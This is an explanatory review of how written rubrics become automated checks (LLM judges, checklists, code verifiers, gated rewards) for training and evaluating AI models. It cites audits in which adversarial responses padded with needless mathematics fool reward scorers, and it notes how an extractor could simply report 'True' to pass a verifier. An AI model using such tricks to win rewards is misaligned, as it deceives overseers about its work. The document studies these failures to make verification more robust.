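# Turning Soft Evaluation Rubrics into Executable Checks for Training and Overseeing AI

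## What does it mean to turn a rubric into an executable check?

A rubric is a written set of criteria, often weighted, for judging a piece of work. Each criterion is one requirement, such as "names the side effects" or "uses plain language". Rubrics come from education, where a teacher using an analytic rubric grades each criterion separately. With a holistic rubric, the teacher considers all the criteria together and assigns a single grade, which is quicker but gives the student less information about what to fix. Educators usually call a list of yes-or-no items a checklist and reserve "rubric" for criteria with descriptions of weak, middling and strong work, but AI researchers use "rubric" for both.

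Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, trace how the practice entered AI. Until about 2023, developers mostly judged a model's output as a whole. They combined people's preferences between answers into a single score, which gave little insight into why an answer had succeeded or failed. Researchers then began to write down the criteria for judging answers, at first as a few dimensions to score and later as long lists of small requirements. For HealthBench, a 2025 test of medical conversation, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 dialogues. Developers now also use such lists to provide the training signal for models.

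A person can apply a written criterion by reading the work, but automating that judgment requires a check, which is a repeatable procedure that takes an output and returns a verdict on a criterion. The verifier is whatever issues the verdict. It can be a program, an LLM judge (a large language model that grades another model's output), or a combination of the two. A program that always gives the same verdict on the same input is a deterministic verifier. For training and automated oversight, a check is executable if it runs without human involvement.

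Reinforcement learning is the main reason for wanting such checks. The model being trained writes several answers to a prompt, and a check gives each answer a number, the reward. The algorithm then adjusts the model's weights slightly to make answers with above-average rewards more likely and the rest less likely. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses GRPO, a common algorithm of this type. In GRPO, the push on each answer is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If four answers earn 1, 1, 0 and 0, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the good answers get a push of +1 and the bad ones −1. If all four earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from that prompt. The original standard affects training only through the reward, so scoring errors matter more in training than in testing.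 Yu and colleagues point out that an error on a fixed set of answers only adds noise, while a systematic error during training becomes an incentive.

Training requires too many verdicts for human graders. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained on about 20,000 medical prompts, with 16 sampled answers per prompt and rubrics of 7 to 20 criteria. Judging every criterion separately would take between 2.2 and 6.4 million verdicts for one pass through the data. Anyone can also inspect a computable check by reading the question or word list behind it and rerunning it on a disputed answer. Yu and colleagues have their scoring model write a record for every criterion so that people can review how a reward came about.

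Repeatability is less secure. A deterministic verifier has it by definition, but an LLM judge can give different verdicts on the same material. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) studied this variation within individual judges by running each one ten times, and its full experiment with four judges cost around $5,000. The usual remedy is to run the judge more than once, which raises the cost. In the experiments of *RAR^2* (2026), a training method that estimates how reliable each rubric's verdicts are, results improved as the number of judgements per rubric rose to five. Going from five to seven took 40 per cent more judge calls and changed performance by at most 0.54 per cent.

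### From one overall verdict to a program

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the request "explain blockchain to my grandparents" as an example of an implicit requirement. The user never mentions jargon, but a good answer has to avoid it. Made explicit, the criterion might be that the answer uses no technical term the grandparents would not know, unless it explains the term in everyday words. A check on that criterion can err by passing an answer that fails it (a false accept) or by failing an answer that meets it (a false reject).

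Two sample replies from *Language Models in Dialogue* (2024), a paper on conversational norms, help to test the possible checks. Both respond to a request to explain blockchain's importance in simple terms. The paper classes one as overly technical, and that reply mentions a distributed ledger, cryptographic hash functions and consensus algorithms. It classes the other as acceptable: "Blockchain is crucial because it makes transactions secure and transparent without a central authority."

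The softest check is a holistic judgement, where an LLM judge reads the answer and returns one overall verdict. The technical reply is a likely false accept, because it is accurate, dense and confident, and nothing directs the judge to consider the grandparents. The acceptable reply is a likely false reject, because a judge may mark down a single sentence as thin. Zhang and colleagues assembled 1,147 pairs of answers, selected for traps such as a worse answer that is longer, better formatted or more assured in tone. Seven language models judging without a rubric picked the better answer in 39 to 57 per cent of pairs, where chance would give 50. The pairs were chosen to be hard, so these figures are weak evidence about everyday accuracy, but they do show that the judges' errors tend to favour polished answers.

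Scored dimensions give the judge more guidance. *SPRI* (2025), a method for generating guidance fitted to each request, includes a rubric for explaining blockchain in simple, non-technical terms. The rubric, written by the 2024 language model Llama 3.1 70B, describes every score from 1 to 5. It combines accuracy, coverage of applications and plain language in one scale, where an analytic rubric would score plain language separately, and this causes errors. A jargon-free answer that leaves out the key applications fits the description of a 1, which makes it a false reject on the jargon criterion. Someone also has to choose the pass mark. If it is 3, an accurate, wide-ranging answer with one unexplained term could well pass, because leftover jargon appears in the description of a 2 but not of a 3.

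An atomic criterion is a single yes-or-no question about one thing, here "Does the answer explain every technical term it uses?" A rubric made up of such questions is called a checklist, in both AI and education. Chen and colleagues describe the change as a move from asking "how much" to asking "whether". The question is now precise, but a language model still has to answer it. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) documents judges that overlook explicit requirements and judges that add their own. In one case, a criterion called for merging similar software tests into parameterised ones. The judge, GPT-5.4, found some parameterised tests and passed the code, even though repetitive ones remained. In the blockchain example, the same error would pass an answer that explains "ledger" and "node" but not "hash". A judge that adds requirements could make a false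 reject, failing a plain answer because it never describes how the blocks link together, which the question did not ask about.

Some checks split the work between a model and a program. The model copies out each technical term together with the words that explain it, and the program tests that no explanation is blank. Yu and colleagues require the program to test a value taken from the answer, not a judgement made by the extracting model. If the program only confirms that the model reported "no jargon", the check is still an LLM judge. They also hide the expected value from the extracting model, since it might otherwise copy that value instead of finding it in the answer. In the blockchain example, a false accept is "a hash, that is, a cryptographic digest", where the explanation is present but useless. A false reject occurs when the answer explains a term two sentences before using it and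 the model misses the connection, leaving a blank. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) instead uses a judge that runs Python code to verify mechanical constraints and relies on its own reasoning for questions of meaning.

At the hard end, a program does the checking alone, perhaps with a word list. Rakedzon, Segev and colleagues (2017), in *Automatic jargon identifier for scientists engaging with the public*, counted the words in about 250,000 BBC articles from 2012 to 2015 and classed as jargon any word that appeared fewer than 50 times. A strict check could fail every answer that contains such a word. "Miners race to add the next block" would probably pass, since each word is familiar and only the meaning is technical. Rakedzon and colleagues met the same problem with "fatigue" in its engineering sense. The most likely false rejection involves "blockchain", which was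 rare in the news of those years. If it falls below the threshold, any answer about blockchain that uses the word fails.

The other candidate is a reading-grade formula. The best known, Flesch–Kincaid, estimates the years of American schooling that a text demands:

grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

Suppose an answer reads, "Each node runs a hash on the block. The nonce must fit. Then the block joins the chain." It has 18 one-syllable words in three sentences, so the formula gives it a grade of −1.45, below the first year of school. A grandparent without a computing background would not understand it. The acceptable reply above has 14 words and 27 syllables in one sentence, so it scores 12.6, a college reading level. Any sensible cut-off would therefore accept the bad answer and reject the good one.

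These texts are short, and formulas do worse on short texts, but the pattern holds on longer ones. Cachola, Khashabi and Dredze (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, found that Flesch–Kincaid placed a children's summary about wind power at college-graduate level and a medical abstract full of technical abbreviations, spelled out but hardly explained, at tenth-grade level. On 60 research summaries that people had rated for reading ease, the formula's correlation with the ratings was 0.16, compared with 0.56 for the best of five language models. *Readability Reconsidered* (2025) compared measures on five datasets and likewise found that language-model judges tracked human ratings better than formulas did, though still far from perfectly. So for this criterion, the most repeatable check is among the least accurate. By contrast, a program could check a 150-word limit accurately, because that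 criterion is itself a word count.

### Where the meaning slips

A check can deviate from its standard when the criterion is written down (formation) or when it is applied to an output (execution). If a model drafts a rubric for the grandparents' request and lists "defines a block" and "mentions security" but nothing about jargon, formation has failed, and even a careful judge cannot correct the verdict. If the rubric does include the jargon question but the judge overlooks "hash", execution has failed.

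Zhang and colleagues separated rubric formation from execution by keeping each judge and its procedure fixed and varying only the rubric. Gemini 3 Flash chose the better answer in 56.4 per cent of pairs with no rubric, 58.0 per cent with a rubric it wrote itself, and 85.3 per cent with one written by human annotators, who had seen the instruction but not the answers. Across seven judges, all models available by early 2026, accuracy was 22 to 28 points higher with the human rubrics than with the models' own. On these pairs, at least, formation was the larger problem. Zhang and colleagues attribute Gemini's remaining gap of about 15 points partly to execution errors and partly to real ambiguity about which answer is better, but the experiment does not measure how much each contributes.

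In one of their cases, a formation error, a user asked what the savings would be on "120000 for 30 year" without giving an interest rate. The human rubric required the answer to point out that the rate was missing, but the model's rubric scored the arithmetic, so an answer that invented a rate of 3 per cent beat one that asked for it. In another case, a clear execution error, the human rubric demanded a complete, drop-in piece of code. The judge noted that one answer failed this requirement but chose it anyway for its better explanation.

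Replacing a judge with a program removes most execution error, so the accuracy of the check then depends mainly on formation. Rakedzon and colleagues' De-jargonizer counts words without error, but "contains no word rarer than 50 appearances in BBC text" is not the criterion anyone had in mind. Cachola and colleagues describe a similar problem with reading-grade formulas. Most of these formulas grew out of school textbooks, where "readable" means suited to a certain year of education, whereas a plain-language summary is readable if a non-expert adult can get the gist.

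Measurement theory describes this difference as one between reliability and validity. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, treat a rubric as a measuring instrument, which is reliable if its evaluations are reproducible and has content validity if its criteria cover what they should. Subjective wording makes a rubric less reliable, while missing criteria and excessive rigidity make it less valid. They object to judging a rubric only by the results of using it, such as agreement between judges, because this mixes up the quality of the rubric with that of the judge and can fail to catch a rubric that is clear and consistent but measures the wrong thing. For example, two copies of a program that checks for a list of words will always agree, whether or not the list measures the right thing.

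### The case of a single checkable criterion

Formation and execution are both easiest in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which trains a model on answers that a program can mark right or wrong, mostly in mathematics and programming. To relate RLVR to rubrics, Gunjal and colleagues write a criterion as a function c(x, y) that returns 1 if answer y to prompt x meets the criterion and 0 if it does not. A rubric is a weighted list of such functions. RLVR is the special case with a single function, of weight 1, that tests the answer against a known solution or a set of test cases. For "What is 17 × 24?" the function returns 1 when the final answer is 408.

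Even here, the check differs from the standard. A model that reaches 408 by faulty reasoning passes, and a crude text comparison would reject "four hundred and eight". But the gap is narrower than any in the blockchain example, which explains why RLVR took hold in mathematics and code before anyone tried it on advice or explanation.

Yu and colleagues use the term a little more broadly, counting a rubric with several criteria as RLVR if a program can verify every one of them. Their larger point is that verifiability is a property of each criterion rather than of the task as a whole. For example, a request to explain blockchain to one's grandparents in under 150 words contains one requirement that a program can check by counting words, and another that needs a human or AI reader to judge whether the explanation suits what grandparents are likely to know.

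## How is a broad standard broken into yes-or-no questions?

A standard such as "accurate and concise" contains several requirements, and two judges can weigh them differently without either misreading the output. A checklist evaluator separates the requirements in advance. A person or a model drafts yes-or-no questions, removes overlaps, splits any question that covers two things at once, and then freezes the list. An LLM judge answers each question about the output, and a formula combines the answers into a score.

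### Where the questions come from

*CheckEval* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) starts with fixed dimensions of quality, which for summaries are coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. People divide each dimension into parts, because Lee and colleagues found that a model choosing the parts itself often strayed from the benchmark's definitions, for instance by confusing coherence with fluency. The parts of fluency are formatting, grammar, completeness and readability. People also write a seed question for each part, such as "Are all words in the sentence spelled correctly?" GPT-4o then adds more questions. Some cover a different aspect of the same part, such as whether every sentence is complete, and others are narrower, such as whether proper nouns are spelled correctly. Finally, GPT-4o removes questions where "yes" would not mean better text, questions that belong to a different dimension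 and questions that repeat another.

CheckEval applies one list of questions to every summary in a dataset. *TICKing All the Boxes* (Cook, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2024) presents TICK, a method in which a language model writes a new list for each instruction. For a request to explain blockchain to one's grandparents, the list could include a question about unexplained jargon, which a general list on fluency might well lack.

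Writing a separate list of questions for each chat produces a lot of criteria to review. For *Prosa*, a benchmark of 1,000 real chats in Brazilian Portuguese, Malaquias Junior, Bonás and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 write 12,920 criteria, about 13 per chat. Experts can check a single shared list question by question, which matters because rubrics written by models often miss what people consider essential. Scores from separate lists are also hard to compare, since 0.8 on an easy list doesn't indicate the same quality as 0.8 on a demanding one. This matters less in GRPO-style training, which compares answers graded on the same questions.

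*AutoChecklist* (Zhou and Tan, 2026) gathers published methods into a software library with ten ready-made procedures and sorts the methods by how they obtain their questions. Two approaches produce a separate list of questions for each input. A model either writes the questions directly from the instruction, as in TICK, or derives them by comparing good and bad answers. The other three approaches produce one list for a whole dataset. One breaks down expert-defined dimensions, as CheckEval does, another generalises from reviewers' comments, and the third draws on people and models thinking aloud while they evaluate.

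The library also has tools for cleaning up a draft. One merges questions that mean nearly the same thing, another tests whether a language model can enforce each question, and a third searches for a short subset that is still adequate. Removing duplicates leaves fewer questions to run and also affects the score. If the score is the share of "yes" answers, three rewordings of a spelling question make spelling count three times.

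### How the wording changes the score

An atomic question has to be specific enough that different judges would look for the same thing. In *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026), a benchmark of 12,553 unsolved biomedical research questions, "Identifies AQP4 depolarization as a candidate mechanism" is an acceptable criterion (AQP4 is a brain protein), while "Discusses the mechanism well" is not.

Splitting a compound question makes it clearer, but it also changes how the score is calculated. Suppose a user asks how long the Moon takes to orbit the Earth, and the standard is "accurate and concise". One model replies: "What a lovely question! People have watched the Moon for thousands of years. It takes about 27.3 days to orbit the Earth. So, in short, the Moon's orbit lasts about 27.3 days." This reply is accurate but padded. Another model replies "29.5 days", which is concise but wrong, because that is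 the time between full moons.

Accuracy can be split into "Is the orbital period correct?" and "Is everything else in the answer correct?" Concision can be split into "Does the answer leave out irrelevant material?" and "Does it make each point only once?" The padded reply passes both accuracy questions and fails both concision questions. The wrong reply fails only the question about the period. It passes the other accuracy question because it makes no further claims. If the score is the share of "yes" answers, the results are:

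| Checklist | Padded but correct | Short but wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One question: "Is it accurate and concise?" | 0 | 0 |
| Two questions: "Is it accurate?" and "Is it concise?" | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Accuracy whole, concision split in two | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Accuracy split in two, concision whole | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Both split in two | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Both split in two, zero if the period is wrong | 0.50 | 0 |

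The padded reply scores from 0 to 0.67 across the six versions, although neither the reply nor the standard has changed. The wrong reply wins in two of them. Whoever splits a standard into questions therefore also sets weights, often without meaning to.

One remedy is to set the weights openly. Jeong's lists have five to eight criteria, each with a weight *w* of 1, 2 or 3. The judge gives each criterion a verdict *v* of 1 (met), 0.5 (partly met) or 0 (not met), and the score is

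score = Σ *wᵢvᵢ* ÷ Σ *wᵢ*

For a question about treating Alzheimer's disease through the brain's waste-clearance system, the seven criteria have weights that total 18. One criterion of weight 3 requires the answer to acknowledge that no therapy aimed at this system has entered clinical trials for the disease. An answer that omits this but meets every other criterion scores 15/18, or 0.83. Two more criteria, with a combined weight of 5, only require the answer to avoid something, such as inventing trial results. A blank answer would meet both and score 5/18, or 0.28, much as "29.5 days" gained a point by making no other claims.

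### Mandatory and optional questions

Weights still allow strengths to make up for a fatal flaw. Maloo (2026), in *KWBench*, a set of 223 professional tasks such as assessing a takeover offer, prevents this with a gate. Each task has five mandatory questions, five "good-to-have" and five "ideal". If the answer fails any mandatory question, it scores zero. Otherwise,

score = 0.40 + 0.35*g* + 0.25*i*

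where *g* and *i* are the shares of good-to-have and ideal questions that it passes. An answer that passes all the mandatory questions, four of the good-to-have and two of the ideal scores 0.40 + 0.28 + 0.10 = 0.78. If it fails one mandatory question, it drops to 0, whereas a plain share of "yes" answers would only fall from 11/15 to 10/15.

Maloo defends the gate with the example of a performance plan for a talented but destructive engineer who once sued an employer for wrongful termination. If the plan includes a subjective goal such as "demonstrate professionalism", he can argue that the standard was biased, even if the other four goals are well drafted. The best of 16 models, Claude Opus 4.6, cleared the gate on 27.9 per cent of tasks. Models that scored zero still passed roughly half of the optional questions, so an average would have given them substantial credit for polished work on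 the wrong problem.

The gate also magnifies the judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly fails 5 per cent of the mandatory requirements that an answer meets, and the errors are independent, an answer that meets all five requirements passes with probability 0.95⁵, or 77 per cent. Nearly a quarter of such answers would score zero. A gate therefore suits requirements that are both essential and easy to judge, but essential requirements are often the hardest to judge.

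Maloo makes one exception to the rule of atomic wording. Each task has one mandatory question that combines the facts anyone could copy from the supplied files. Asking about these facts separately would take up places meant for questions about whether the model understood the situation.

The benchmarks also differ in how many questions they give the judge at once. KWBench asks one at a time, so a success on one point cannot offset a failure on another. CheckEval puts several related questions in one prompt, which is cheaper, and in a pilot comparison Lee and colleagues saw no noticeable difference from asking them separately.

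### What the questions buy

The clearest gain is that different judges agree more often. Lee and colleagues tested 12 judge models from 2024 with CheckEval and with G-Eval, in which the judge rates each dimension on a numerical scale. Average agreement between the judges was 0.45 higher with CheckEval. Its scores also tracked human ratings better, as measured by Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores rank the outputs in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. On summaries, the judges' correlations with people ranged from 0.18 to 0.52 with G-Eval and from 0.41 to 0.55 with CheckEval. All 12 judges improved on summaries and 10 of 12 on dialogue. The checklist mostly helped judges that had used the rating scale badly. On summaries, GPT-4o rose from 0.32 to 0.50, while GPT-4 Turbo, already among the best, rose only from 0.51 to 0.52.

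Lists written for each instruction produce a smaller gain. In *TICKing All the Boxes*, an LLM judge's verdict exactly matched human preferences in 46.4 per cent of cases when it scored the output directly, and in 52.2 per cent when it used the TICK method. Giving the lists to human raters raised their agreement with one another from 0.194 to 0.256, which is still low. The same group later used such lists as a training reward in *Check Your Work* (2026).

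Zhou and Tan tested their versions of these methods with GPT-5 as the judge. On 100 pairs of answers, the TICK procedure gave the answer people preferred a higher score in 75 pairs, a lower score in 10 and an equal score in 15. Short lists naturally produce ties, since a list of five equally weighted questions allows only six different scores. The methods did worse on material they weren't designed for. On 100 replies by authors to their peer reviewers, scores from four kinds of list correlated only weakly with the reviewers' ratings of the papers (0.19 to 0.27). A strong correlation was unlikely, though, because a paper's rating depends on much besides the reply.

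Malaquias Junior and colleagues tested whether the choice of judge affects a ranking of 16 models. When three judges each gave a single score from 1 to 10, the two that differed most agreed on the rank of only 7 models. With yes-or-no criteria they agreed on 14, and after filtering, all three judges agreed on all 16. The improvement is smaller than it sounds, because the rankings from single scores already had an average correlation of 0.986, and most disagreements were between neighbouring ranks. The filters also used verdicts on the same 16 models from the same three judges, so the result before filtering, 14, is the fairer figure.

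Those filters removed 35 per cent of the criteria. Most of the rules are uncontroversial, such as dropping a criterion that every model passes or whose verdict changes when the judge is rerun. A riskier rule drops any criterion that the two top-scoring models fail and the lowest-scoring model passes. Such a criterion may be faulty, but it may instead detect a real weakness of strong models, such as wordiness.

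OpenBioRQ reports the largest gain in agreement between LLM judges. The Spearman correlation between them was 0.35 when they rated answers freely on a few abstract dimensions, and 0.82 when they used a frozen checklist for each question. Jeong attributes the gain to the freezing, since every judge then evaluates the same criteria instead of interpreting a dimension in its own way.

Freezing a list makes the scores more reliable, because judges agree with each other more, but it does not make them more valid. The judges could still disagree with medical experts, whose judgement Jeong has not yet compared with the checklist scores.

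Two LLM judges can agree with each other much more than either agrees with a human reader, as happened in a separate part of OpenBioRQ that did not use the checklists. The judges decided whether cited papers supported the claims attached to them. Their agreement was 0.755 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. When a person without medical training labelled 50 of the citations, agreement with the two judges was only 0.29 and 0.51. The sample deliberately included many cases on which the judges disagreed, which lowers these figures, and the person may have accepted papers that were merely on the right topic. The comparison therefore cannot settle who was right.

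### Where checklists do not help

Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025), in *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, compared AI judging with and without checklists. GPT-4o wrote the checklists in six ways that varied in length, detail and revision. The eight judges, GPT-4o and seven open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, chose the better answer in each of 885 pairs and rated 250 answers from 1 to 5. The researchers suspected that a checklist helps mainly when a judge is unsure, so they ran each judge ten times without one and used a checklist only where the ten verdicts varied enough.

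In the pairwise task, this selective use made a statistically significant difference in 20 of the 48 combinations of judge and list type, all from four of the eight judges. Even so, six of the eight did worst with no list. In the rating task, none of the 48 combinations showed a significant difference. No way of writing lists was best in every case.

One likely reason for the contrast is disagreement among the human raters. People agreed on more than 90 per cent of the pairs, but on the 1-to-5 ratings their agreement coefficient was 0.353 for the easier prompts and 0.519 for the harder ones, and no judge can closely match ratings that the raters disagree on. The rating task was also smaller, so modest gains would have been harder to detect. The judges in this study answered the questions and then gave their own overall verdict, whereas CheckEval calculates the score from the answers. The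 results are therefore better evidence about using lists of questions to help a judge than about computing scores from the answers.

Furuhashi and colleagues then took lists that had moved a small judge, Qwen2.5-7B, away from the human ratings, and removed one question at a time to find which ones did harm. For about 40 per cent of the questions, removal brought the judge closer to the human ratings, though usually only slightly. The researchers read the most harmful questions and found more than 85 per cent of them reasonable. About 10 per cent covered too little of what made an answer good, and a few concerned clarity or points that the task did not strictly require. Of the reasonable questions, 77 per cent overlapped with ones that people had written for the same tasks.

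One task was to rewrite an email requesting a day off in a more professional manner. The same question, "Does the rewritten email maintain a professional tone throughout?", improved the match with human ratings in some lists and worsened it in another. Furuhashi and colleagues see results like these as a sign that human evaluation is inconsistent. The small judge may also have answered good questions badly, and removing single questions cannot distinguish between these explanations. Either way, reading a question is not enough to predict whether it will help.

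Porbeck, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity*, compared LLM judges with people on four pass-or-fail criteria. Twelve participants, mostly computer science students, and three LLM judges marked 24 explanations of software failures. On average, the judges matched individual human labels 86 per cent of the time on whether the explanation identified the problem, 74 per cent on whether its causal chain was clear, 88 per cent on whether a developer could act on it, and only 58 per cent on whether it was brief.

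Porbeck and colleagues conclude that LLM judges are a reliable stand-in for people on the three causal and practical criteria, but the pass rates make this less convincing. People passed 91, 78 and 90 per cent of the explanations on those criteria and 58 per cent on brevity. A judge that passed every explanation would have agreed with people at those same rates, which are slightly higher than the LLM judges' average agreement on all four criteria. The high agreement is therefore weak evidence that the judges can recognise a bad explanation. Testing that ability would require more bad explanations.

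"Is it brief?" is a yes-or-no question about one thing, but it sets no length limit, so each reader has to choose one. The judges passed about 90 per cent of explanations on brevity and were far more lenient than people. The people were not unanimous about the brevity of any of the 24 explanations, and they rated it the hardest criterion to judge.

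## Which criteria can a program check, and what is done with the rest?

A program can count words, so replacing "Is it brief?" with "Is it under 150 words?" ends the disagreement between judges. Programs can also check that an answer has three bullet points or contains the word "refund". IFEval, a benchmark released in 2023, consists of requests with such constraints. It became the most common test of how well language models follow instructions, and its main score is the share of answers that meet every constraint in their request.

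Requests also contain requirements that a program cannot check by counting, such as a formal tone. In *VERIF*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025) use code to check hard constraints and an LLM judge to check soft ones. They count only length, format and keyword constraints as hard. They first tested this split on pairs of answers, where the check had to pick the one that followed the instruction better. In some pairs the worse answer broke only hard constraints, and in others only soft ones. The judge was QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model from early 2025.

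| Check | Hard constraints broken (% right) | Soft constraints broken (% right) | All pairs (% right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code only | 60.6 | 13.2 | 48.6 |
| LLM judge only | 31.5 | 48.1 | 37.4 |
| Code for hard, judge for soft | 61.3 | 48.1 | 58.1 |

Many of the scores are below the 50 per cent that random guessing would get, probably because a check that gives both answers the same verdict picks neither. The judge did worst on length and keywords, and Peng and colleagues suspect it could not count reliably. Newer models may count better, but even a judge that never miscounted would cost far more to run than a few lines of code.

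The training requests needed constraints that an answer could meet, so a model was given existing answers and described constraints that each one already satisfied. A script set the length limits by measuring the answers. Another model wrote Python code to check the hard constraints, and a manual review found almost no errors in it. This produced about 22,000 requests with an average of 6.2 constraints each, and roughly 78 per cent of the constraints were soft. The reward is the average of two yes-or-no verdicts, one from the code on all the hard constraints and one from the judge on all the soft ones. An answer that meets every hard constraint but misses one soft constraint therefore earns 0.5.

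This training raised the IFEval score of an open model, Tulu 3 SFT, from 68.4 to 84.5 per cent. Its score on CFBench, which covers a wider range of constraints, rose from 63 to 72. When the reward came from code alone, the IFEval score still rose, to 74.7, but the CFBench score fell from 63 to 59. Rewarding only what code could check seems to have made the model worse at meeting the other constraints.

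Using the judge for every criterion worked better than the accuracy test would suggest, and the trained model scored 81.7 on IFEval and 70 on CFBench. But scoring a batch of 512 answers took about 180 seconds on eight GPUs, roughly 80 per cent of the time for each training step. A smaller judge trained on QwQ-32B's verdicts needed one GPU and 120 seconds, and a model trained with it scored 80.0 on IFEval.

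### Extracting a value before checking it

A word limit applies to the whole text, so a program can check it directly. More often, the fact to be checked is in free prose. Suppose the question is when the last train leaves, and the answer says "quarter past six in the evening". A program searching for "18:15" would reject it. In RLR³, a training method Yu and colleagues developed at Huawei for questions about images, a language model first extracts the time from the answer and writes it in a standard form. A deterministic verifier then compares it with the target.

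Several models draft each rubric independently, and another model merges the drafts, keeping only criteria that appear in most of the drafts. Every criterion has a description, a weight from 1 to 3 and a label, "essential" or "additional". It also has either a verifier with a target value or a reference text for an LLM judge. The six verifiers check text, mathematical expressions, times, lists, boxes drawn on an image and points on an image. The expression verifier treats 4/6 and 2/3 as equal, and the text verifier gives partial credit for near matches.

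In the data that Yu and colleagues used to train their scoring model, 61 per cent of the criteria had a verifier. In Peng and colleagues' data, about 22 per cent were hard constraints. Part of the difference comes from the tasks, since questions about images often have a known answer. The extraction step also lets a program check more criteria.

That share would be easy to inflate. Yu and colleagues give the example of a criterion that requires the response to describe a man's red hat correctly and place him on the correct side of a bicycle. The extracting model could read the response and output "True", and the verifier could then confirm that "True" equals "True". The comparison would be deterministic, but the model would have made the whole judgement. Yu and colleagues have a rule against such checks, which they enforce by showing rubric-drafting models only the verifiers suited to the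 task. A criterion like the one about the hat goes to the judge, which awards 0, 0.5 or 1.

The extracting model does not see the target value, and neither it nor the judge sees the image, because either might work out the answer from the picture and treat it as part of the response. The judge sees the reference text because it has to compare meanings.

One of their cases shows how extraction can change a score. The question was which power plant component uses coal and water to make steam, and the correct answer was "boiler". The response discussed combustion at length and mentioned "the main heat exchange vessel of the system", but never named the part. The extracting model found no name and returned an empty value, so the verifier gave 0. An LLM judge gave full credit, although its explanation noted that "boiler" was missing.

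### Cancelling the reward for an essential failure

RLR³ adds up the weighted criterion scores, but sets the reward to zero if any essential criterion scores below 0.5, or if two or more essential criteria score at least 0.5 but less than 1. Repetition loops and mixed languages also set the reward to zero. For a rubric with two essential criteria of weights 3 and 2 and an additional one of weight 1, scores of 1, 0.5 and 1 give 3 + 1 + 1 = 5 out of 6. If the second essential score drops to 0, the reward is 0 instead of 4. If both essential scores are 0.5, the reward is 0 instead of 3.5. This gate is slightly less strict than the one in KWBench because it allows one half-met requirement, while in KWBench a single failed mandatory question always gives zero.

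Yu and colleagues also make the gate stricter by first rescaling each criterion's scores within the group of answers to the same prompt. They rescale because raw scores can bunch together. A transcription with one mistake and another with ten can both score above 0.9, which leaves little difference for training to use. After rescaling, only the best answer in the group can have a full score on a criterion where the scores differ. An answer that scores 0.95 on two essential transcriptions therefore gets no reward if other answers in its group score 0.99 on both. The gate was meant to stop extra detail from making up for a critical failure, but here it also rejects a nearly perfect answer.

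### What the verifiers gained

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, an open vision-language model, on three public datasets. For each dataset, they compared RLR³ with ordinary RLVR, which rewards only the final answer. Before this training, the model averaged 73.5 across 15 benchmarks of mathematics, counting, and reading charts and documents.

| Training data | RLVR | RLR³ |
|---|---|---|
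| ViRL | 76.4 | 77.7 |
| OpenMMR | 76.4 | 78.1 |
| DeepVision | 77.4 | 78.2 |

RLR³ scored higher in 31 of the 45 individual comparisons, lower in 12 and the same in 2. The largest gain was 7.0 points and the largest loss was 3.6, both on mathematics benchmarks. Most of the improvement over the untrained model came with RLVR alone, and the rubrics added 0.8 to 1.7 points.

Two features of the design make that gain hard to interpret. For each run, Yu and colleagues saved ten versions of the model and reported the one with the best average on the same 15 benchmarks. This inflates the scores of both methods, and differences of about a point could depend on which version happened to do well. They also did not train a model with an LLM judge scoring every criterion, so the gain could come from having more criteria than RLVR, regardless of whether a program or an LLM checks them.

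Their audits test the verifiers more directly. They took 1,000 ordinary responses and had a language model write 1,000 bad ones, in four groups of 250. One group discussed the problem without giving a final answer, one was off topic, and one was plausible but wrong. The fourth, adversarial group used tricks that had fooled the scoring model before, such as obscuring the question with needless mathematics and claiming that the result followed. The table gives the false-accept rate for each group.

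| Set-up | No final answer (%) | Off topic (%) | Plausible but wrong (%) | Adversarial (%) | Accuracy on ordinary responses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 11.5 | 1.5 | 5.6 | 18.0 | 95.0 |
| Image visible | 14.1 | 2.1 | 6.6 | 18.7 | 94.9 |
| Unlimited exposure, including target values | 15.7 | 1.9 | 7.5 | 22.4 | 94.6 |
| No deterministic verifier | 15.1 | 1.9 | 7.1 | 21.2 | 95.3 |

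On ordinary responses, the four set-ups perform almost equally well, with the one without a verifier slightly ahead, so testing only on these responses would show no reason to use verifiers. On the bad responses, the verifiers prevented about a quarter of the false accepts when the final answer was missing and about a seventh in the adversarial group.

The remaining errors are substantial. In the adversarial group, the full method wrongly credited 21.4 per cent of the criteria that had a verifier, compared with 13.7 per cent of those that went to the judge. The two sets of criteria differ, so this does not mean that judges are safer, but it does show that a deterministic comparison offers limited protection when a language model chooses the value to compare. Language models also supplied and reviewed the reference labels for the audit, so some of the counted errors may be labelling mistakes.

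### Logical steps as criteria

A program called a solver can also determine whether a step in a deductive argument follows from the steps before it, provided the statements are in formal logic. A solver determines whether a set of statements can all be true together. To test a step, it takes the premises the step relies on and adds the negation of the conclusion. If these statements cannot all be true together, the conclusion follows from the premises.

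*Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) illustrates a faulty step with an example in which all managers and all engineers have access to a system, and Alex is an engineer but not a manager. "Alex is an engineer, so Alex has access" passes, because denying the conclusion contradicts the premises. "Alex is not a manager, so Alex lacks access" fails, because the premise that all managers have access doesn't rule out access for someone who isn't a manager.

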